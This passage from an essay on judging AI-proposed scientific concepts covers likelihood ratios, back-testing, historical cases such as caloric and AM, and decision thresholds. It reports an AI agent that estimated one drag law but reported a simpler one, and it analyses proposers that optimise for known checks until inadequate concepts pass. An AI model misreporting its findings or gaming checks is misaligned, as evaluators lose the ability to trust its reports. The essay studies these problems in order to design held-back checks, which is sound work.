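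The researchers also built 24 systems whose correct short descriptions they knew, and added 72 empty descriptions. Closure alone accepted all 24 correct descriptions but also 47 of the empty ones (65%). The two tests together accepted all 24 correct descriptions and rejected all 72 empty ones.

The value of passing a check can be expressed as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of adequate candidates that pass / share of inadequate candidates that pass.

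A ratio of 1 means that a pass provides no evidence. For closure alone the ratio is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5. For the two tests together it looks infinite because none of the 72 empty candidates passed both, but that sample is too small to show that none ever would. The true share of empty candidates that would pass could be as high as 4%, so a safer figure for the ratio is about 20.

A check has to do more than reject nonsense. The same paper examined features, which are recurring patterns that a program picks out of a language model's internal activity. Researchers usually label a feature by the examples that activate it most. This labelling test rejected all 16 useless features the researchers planted. But when they removed real features that had passed, only 45% of the removals particularly damaged the model's predictions about the labelled concept, compared with 0.5% for matched controls.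 The labels were therefore informative but often claimed too much, although the removal test may have missed some real effects.

### Back-testing on research published later

We know what became of many past scientific concepts, so an evaluator can use them to back-test a method. The evaluator gives the method only the information available before some date, then compares its output with what happened afterwards.

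In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran a back-test on research about language models. They broke papers down into "idea atoms", which are recurring techniques and mechanisms. The papers published before 2025 contained 191 atoms, which form 1,143,135 possible combinations of three. One program scored each combination's coherence, or how much it resembled the combinations in real papers. Another scored its availability, or how well placed existing researchers were to think of it, judging by their earlier work. The team then counted how many of the 10,000 highest-ranked combinations, less than 1% of the total, appeared in papers from 2025.

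| Ranking | Combinations found, of 2,424 in 2025 papers | Strictly novel ones found, of 1,411 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 21 | 12 |
| Coherence only | 762 (35.9 times chance) | 29 (2.35 times chance) |
| Coherence, with some weight on low availability | 453 (21.4 times chance) | 40 (3.24 times chance) |

A combination counts as strictly novel if its three atoms had never appeared together in an earlier paper. The other 1,013 combinations in the 2025 papers had appeared before, and ranking by coherence found 733 of them (72%). So nearly all of the 35.9 comes from finding combinations that people had already used.

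The 3.24 figure is more relevant to new concepts, but it is a modest result. The ranking that produced it still missed 97% of the strictly novel combinations. The researchers tried eleven weightings, including this one, so part of its advantage over coherence alone may be luck. The method can also only recombine atoms already in the literature. Artiles and colleagues say that producing new basic concepts would need something more, and they call their one-year test an early proxy.

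Most of the 10,000 combinations did not appear in 2025, but this doesn't make them mistakes. *Hakken* (2026), which describes a system for predicting discoveries, points out that an unconfirmed prediction may concern a discovery nobody has made yet. A back-test can therefore show how many later ideas a method found, but it can't reliably show how many bad ideas the method proposed. This is a serious gap because the likelihood ratio depends on both.

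### Why later use is weak evidence of adequacy

When a concept does appear in later papers, this shows only that people took it up. Astrologers have used star signs for more than two thousand years. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, but biologists mostly ignored it until 1900, so a back-test ending in 1890 would have counted his hereditary factors as a failure.

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, measured how easily research questions attract later attention. The questions were about the atmospheres of distant planets and were written from papers published up to the end of 2020. Mao froze each list of questions before looking at later papers, to keep those papers from influencing the wording. A language model then judged whether papers from 2021 onwards had taken up each question.

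The simplest method picked a random paper and asked whether its main result was robust. Later papers addressed 73% of these questions to some extent, compared with 96% of those a language model wrote when asked directly for valuable questions. If such a simple method does this well, attention from later papers is a very weak check. The gap was smaller on a harder measure, with later papers substantially answering 11% of the simple method's questions and 15% of the language model's.

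An idea can also attract attention from people who are proving it wrong. One of Mao's questions concerned a 2017 finding that the planet HD 209458 b has unusually little water in its atmosphere. Three later analyses took up the question, and all concluded that the amount of water is about normal. Mao recorded separately whether later work took up the question and whether its premise held, and counted the question as a success. For a new concept, such attention might be a failure, so an evaluator needs to keep the same two records.

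The labels are not very reliable. Two people who applied them to the same 90 items agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.17). The most advanced AI models agreed with each other much more (0.60), so comparing only the models would have made the labels look far more reliable than they are.

Some later events are better evidence than publication. An evaluator can look at whether people kept using a concept after a rival became available, whether it led to predictions that could have failed, and whether people outside the original group found it useful. The test set should also include concepts that were popular for a time and then dropped, because a check that passes every popular concept would do well on a set containing only concepts that lasted.

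### Models trained only on old texts

A modern language model that judges historical concepts has been trained on text that shows what became of them. Telling the model to behave as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

Some researchers have therefore trained models only on old texts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, patents and journals from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes such a test by Michael Hla, an independent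 researcher. Hla trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model mostly failed, often imitating the language of old physics texts. Hla had also given it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity, so even a success would have depended partly on Einstein's own idea.

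Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Old documents may have the wrong date or a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues found that talkie knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. According to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one of Hla's models, the standard version's training data includes some material from after 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign that later knowledge got in.

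If one of these models fails to make a discovery, that is weak evidence that the discovery was out of reach, because the models are small and their training texts are full of scanning errors. In one comparison, raw machine-scanned text was only 30% as efficient for training as text that people had transcribed.

An evaluator might get more from such a model by using it as a judge. A model whose training stops in 1850 could rate Mendel's factors alongside invented nonsense, which would show the evaluator whether that kind of judgment picks out the concept that lasted. The evaluator could also disguise the concept. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues recast known discoveries in *AInstein* as puzzles without their usual terms, so that a model can't recall the answer from a name. A model may still recognize the puzzle, which the evaluator can test by asking it what the original was.

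### Caloric: a concept that passed and was abandoned

In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier and other chemists explained heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. The concept helped solve a real problem. Isaac Newton had calculated the speed of sound from the pressure *p* and density *ρ* of air:

*v* = √(*p*/*ρ*).

For air at 0°C, this gives about 280 metres per second, but sound actually travels at 331. In 1816 Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the difference. A sound wave squeezes air so quickly that the heat has no time to escape. Laplace thought that the squeezed air released hidden caloric, which warmed it and made it push back harder. The correction multiplies the pressure by a number *γ*, which people can measure separately and which is about 1.4 for air:

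*v* = √(*γp*/*ρ*) ≈ 280 × √1.4 ≈ 331 metres per second.

The corrected formula is still in use, but physicists abandoned caloric in the mid-nineteenth century, after James Joule and others showed that mechanical work can produce heat.

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories, including the caloric theory of heat, that had been successful even though, according to current science, their central concepts correspond to nothing real. He was challenging a common argument for realism, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if its central concepts didn't correspond to anything real. If he is right, an evaluator can't infer from successful predictions that a new concept matches a division in the world.

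Stathis Psillos defended realism by asking which assumptions had produced the success. Laplace's correction assumes that compressing air warms it and that the heat doesn't escape during the compression. It doesn't require heat to be a fluid, so the success supports the parts of the theory that physicists kept. Hasok Chang objected that the fluid was more important to caloric theorists' reasoning than Psillos allowed. Critics also point out that it is easy to identify the essential parts of a theory once we know which ones survived.

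The objection about hindsight is a good one, but an evaluator can still list the assumptions behind a successful prediction before anyone knows whether the concept will survive, then try to derive the same prediction without each one. A contemporary of Laplace could have noticed that the calculation worked equally well if heat was a motion of particles, and so not counted its success as evidence for the fluid.

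AI systems produce the same kind of false positive. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave an AI agent observations from simulated worlds, most of which followed slightly altered laws of physics. Of 20 readable answers, six predicted new observations well but had the wrong law, and three had the right law but predicted badly. In one case, the drag on a moving object grew with its speed to the power of 1.6. The agent estimated a power of about 1.54 but reported the familiar law with a power of 1 because it was simpler, and its answer still passed the prediction test. The test would need to include much faster objects before passing it was strong evidence for the law. The experiment was unfinished and used a single type of agent, so the exact numbers matter less than the occurrence of both kinds of mismatch.

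### AM: how much did the author supply?

Douglas Lenat's 1970s program AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and a few hundred rules of thumb for changing them and deciding which were interesting. It had no concept of number at first, but it seemed to discover counting, multiplication and prime numbers. It also arrived at the conjecture, raised by Christian Goldbach in 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

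These were good concepts by any standard, so checking the concepts themselves would have found nothing wrong. The doubt was about where they came from. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of AI research that builds impressive systems without stating clearly how they work. They questioned whether the rules Lenat had published could account for the discoveries, or whether special steps in the program had contributed to them.

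Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation the same year, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. They credited the programming language LISP, in which small changes to a program often happened to produce useful mathematics. Lenat (1983) had already noted that John McCarthy designed LISP with ties to the foundations of mathematics. When Lenat made the same kinds of changes to rules of thumb, which have no such connection with LISP, the results were nearly always useless.

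That comparison is the most informative part of the episode, because the method of making changes stayed the same and only the subject differed. It suggests that much of AM's success depended on the fit between LISP and mathematics, though AM still contributed something by choosing which concepts to pursue. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and new, but a methodological failure because nobody did follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

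A concept's origin doesn't affect whether it is adequate, and prime numbers are worth having whoever thought of them. But the origin does affect how much an evaluator should expect from the proposer's next concept. If AM's designers supplied most of what made its concepts good, its record in mathematics is a poor reason to trust it in medicine. An evaluator can ask for a full list of the concepts a system produced, including the dull ones nobody mentioned, and run the system on a subject its notation wasn't designed for.

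### Combining three checks

Suppose an evaluator thinks that 10% of the concepts from an AI system are adequate for the stated purpose. Trials on known concepts suggest that adequate ones pass each of three checks 80% of the time and inadequate ones 30% of the time. A new concept passes all three. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 concepts from this system, of which 100 are adequate.

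| | Adequate concepts that pass all three | Inadequate concepts that pass all three | Chance that a concept passing all three is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 100 × 0.8³ ≈ 51 | 900 × 0.3³ ≈ 24 | 68% |
| Checks that repeat one another | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 900 × 0.3 = 270 | 23% |

Each independent pass multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach about 19 to 9 after three passes, a probability of about 68%. If the checks always give the same result, only the first pass raises the odds.

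The checks must be independent among adequate concepts and among inadequate ones, just as Hui and Walter needed their diagnostic tests to be independent among ill people and among healthy people. This condition often fails, for example when all three checks use the same patients. Even partial repetition makes three passes much weaker evidence. If the checks are independent for half of the concepts and identical for the other half, a concept that passes all three has only a 31% chance of being adequate.

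The result also depends on the prior. If the prior is 1% instead of 10%, three independent passes raise it to 16%, and if it is 30%, they raise it to 89%. When a system lists a thousand concepts in an afternoon, each one probably deserves a low prior. The system's own record is a good basis for setting the prior, for example how many of its last fifty proposals passed a full evaluation.

The pass rates are also uncertain. If the evaluator planted 20 inadequate concepts and six passed a check, the observed rate is 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Applying this range to all three checks widens the answer from 68% to anywhere between 26% and 97%. With so few trials, the calculation can't give a precise probability, but it is still useful because it shows whether the verdict depends most on the prior, the pass rates or the assumption of independence.

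### When the proposer has optimised for the checks

The pass rates assume that nobody chose the concept because it passed. A system that knows the checks can run them itself and submit only the concepts that pass. If an inadequate concept has a 30% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a 2.7% chance of passing all three. A system that tries 25 inadequate concepts has about an even chance of finding one that passes all three, and with 100 the chance is about 94%. Training a system on the scores can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

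Suppose this raises the share of inadequate concepts that pass each check from 30% to 70%, while adequate ones still pass 80% of the time. Of 1,000 concepts, about 51 adequate and 309 inadequate ones now pass all three checks. A concept that passes all three therefore has a 14% chance of being adequate, only four percentage points above the 10% prior, even though the checks are independent. Three checks that repeat one another but that the proposer has never seen would raise the chance more.

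A held-back check is one that the proposer couldn't see and nobody used to choose the concept, so it should keep its original pass rates. If the probability starts at 14%, passing one held-back check raises it to 31%, and passing a second independent one raises it to 54%. Failing the first would instead lower it from 14% to about 5%.

Each held-back check works properly only once for a given proposer. If the evaluator reports that a concept failed at a second hospital, the next version may be designed around that hospital. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can report only "passed" or "failed" and keep several checks in reserve. Holding back a different kind of measurement also helps, since a system trained on the field's literature can predict the usual ones.

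The best held-back results are ones that don't exist yet, because no system could have learned them in advance. In August 2026, Mao froze 200 questions from four methods, to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030. An evaluator can do the same with a new concept by recording what it predicts about next year's patients. The drawbacks are the wait and, with some concepts, the chance that publishing the prediction will change what people do.

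### Four verdicts

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between accepting a concept and throwing it away.

| Verdict | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The concept fails an important check, or an existing concept does the same job as well | "Sevener", for people whose surnames have seven letters |
| Keep for study | It may be useful, but the evidence doesn't yet support decisions that depend on it | The diabetes subgroups, for research into causes |
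| Use for a stated purpose | It beats the existing method for that purpose on new cases | "Stranded" food, if it improves predictions of what families throw away |
| Adopt in place of the old concept | It does the old concept's important jobs at least as well, and people can convert their records | The zoologists' "fish", which leaves out whales |

How much evidence is enough depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the concept is adequate, *G* the gain from using it if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Using it is worthwhile on average if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

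*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

For the group of undiagnosed patients that a clustering program found, suppose for simplicity that the gain is always 1. If the hospital uses the group only to decide who gets a phone call after going home, a mistake wastes some time and the loss might be 0.2. The threshold is then 17%, so three repeated checks (23%) would be enough, but three checks that the proposer had optimised for (14%) would not. If the hospital uses the group to decide who gets a drug with side effects, the loss might be 1 and the threshold 50%.

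Replacing an existing diagnosis with the new group needs more evidence because it is hard to undo. Suppose a wrong decision either way means a loss of 1, and undoing a wrong replacement, by retraining staff and reclassifying old patients, adds another 3. The threshold is then 4 / 5, or 80%, which is higher than the 68% that three independent passes gave. But if the hospital keeps recording the old diagnosis alongside the new group, undoing the change might add only 1, which lowers the threshold to 67%, just below 68%. Justifying a decision by making it easier to reverse can therefore take less effort than collecting more evidence.

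These averages can hide who bears the loss. An unneeded phone call is a minor nuisance, but a patient who gets no call because they fall outside the group may come to serious harm. Someone has to decide how to weigh that difference before applying the formula.

Rejecting a concept can also be a serious mistake because, given the verifier gap, part of its value may appear only after people have worked with it. Keeping a promising concept for study takes little effort if one team can do it without asking everyone else to change their vocabulary. That effort adds up when a system produces thousands of concepts, so the evaluator should set a date for dropping any concept that nobody has found a use for by then.

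### When to keep two rival schemes

In a 1783 memoir on heat, Lavoisier and Laplace described two theories, one that heat is a fluid and another that it is the motion of a body's particles, and declined to choose between them. Instead they relied on principles that both theories supported, such as the principle that the total amount of heat stays the same when hot and cold things are simply mixed. Their measurements remained useful after physicists abandoned the fluid theory.

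Keeping both schemes is a good policy when the available evidence doesn't favor either one and most of the work doesn't depend on the choice. There is a more lasting reason to keep both when each is better for a different purpose, as with the virus and symptom definitions of flu. Chang gives a third reason, which is that rival schemes can expose shared mistakes.

Keeping two schemes is harder to justify when people have to act together on the same cases. If ambulance crews and the hospital sort patients into different emergency categories, someone will misread a label. It is safer to choose one scheme for communication and let researchers use the other. It also makes little sense to keep a second scheme that gives the same answers as the first but takes more work.

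Anyone who keeps two schemes should store the original measurements as well as the categories. A hospital that records a patient's platelet count, and not just "group 4", can later reclassify the patient under either scheme or a new one. The evaluator should also look for a case where the schemes give different answers, and agree with supporters of both on what result would favour each.

### What to record

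A later evaluator can reopen a verdict only if they can tell what it depended on. For the undiagnosed patients, the evaluator would add these entries to the standard written down at the start:

- **The concept:** the program, its version, the data it used and the exact rule for assigning a new patient, so that a later change counts as a new proposal.
- **The verdict:** "use for choosing who gets a phone call", with the date and the people responsible.
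- **The checks:** every result, including the failures, and how often known good and bad concepts pass each check.
- **Possible repetition:** any patients, laboratories or models that two checks had in common.
- **What the proposer knew:** the checks it could see, how many groupings it tried, and who picked this one.
- **The assumptions:** the prior, the estimated gains and losses, and who chose them.
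- **Objections:** patients that the group handled badly, and the reasons of any judge who disagreed.
- **Reasons to reopen:** for example, a new laboratory test, use at a different kind of hospital, or three months in which the old method predicts better.

The last entry is easiest to write before anyone becomes attached to the concept. In 1780, a supporter of caloric could have agreed that a body holds only a limited amount of the fluid, and that finding one that gave off heat without limit would be a reason to reconsider the concept. In 1798 Count Rumford reported such a case. When he bored a cannon with a blunt tool, the metal produced heat for as long as the horses turned the machine. Many physicists still kept the concept for decades.
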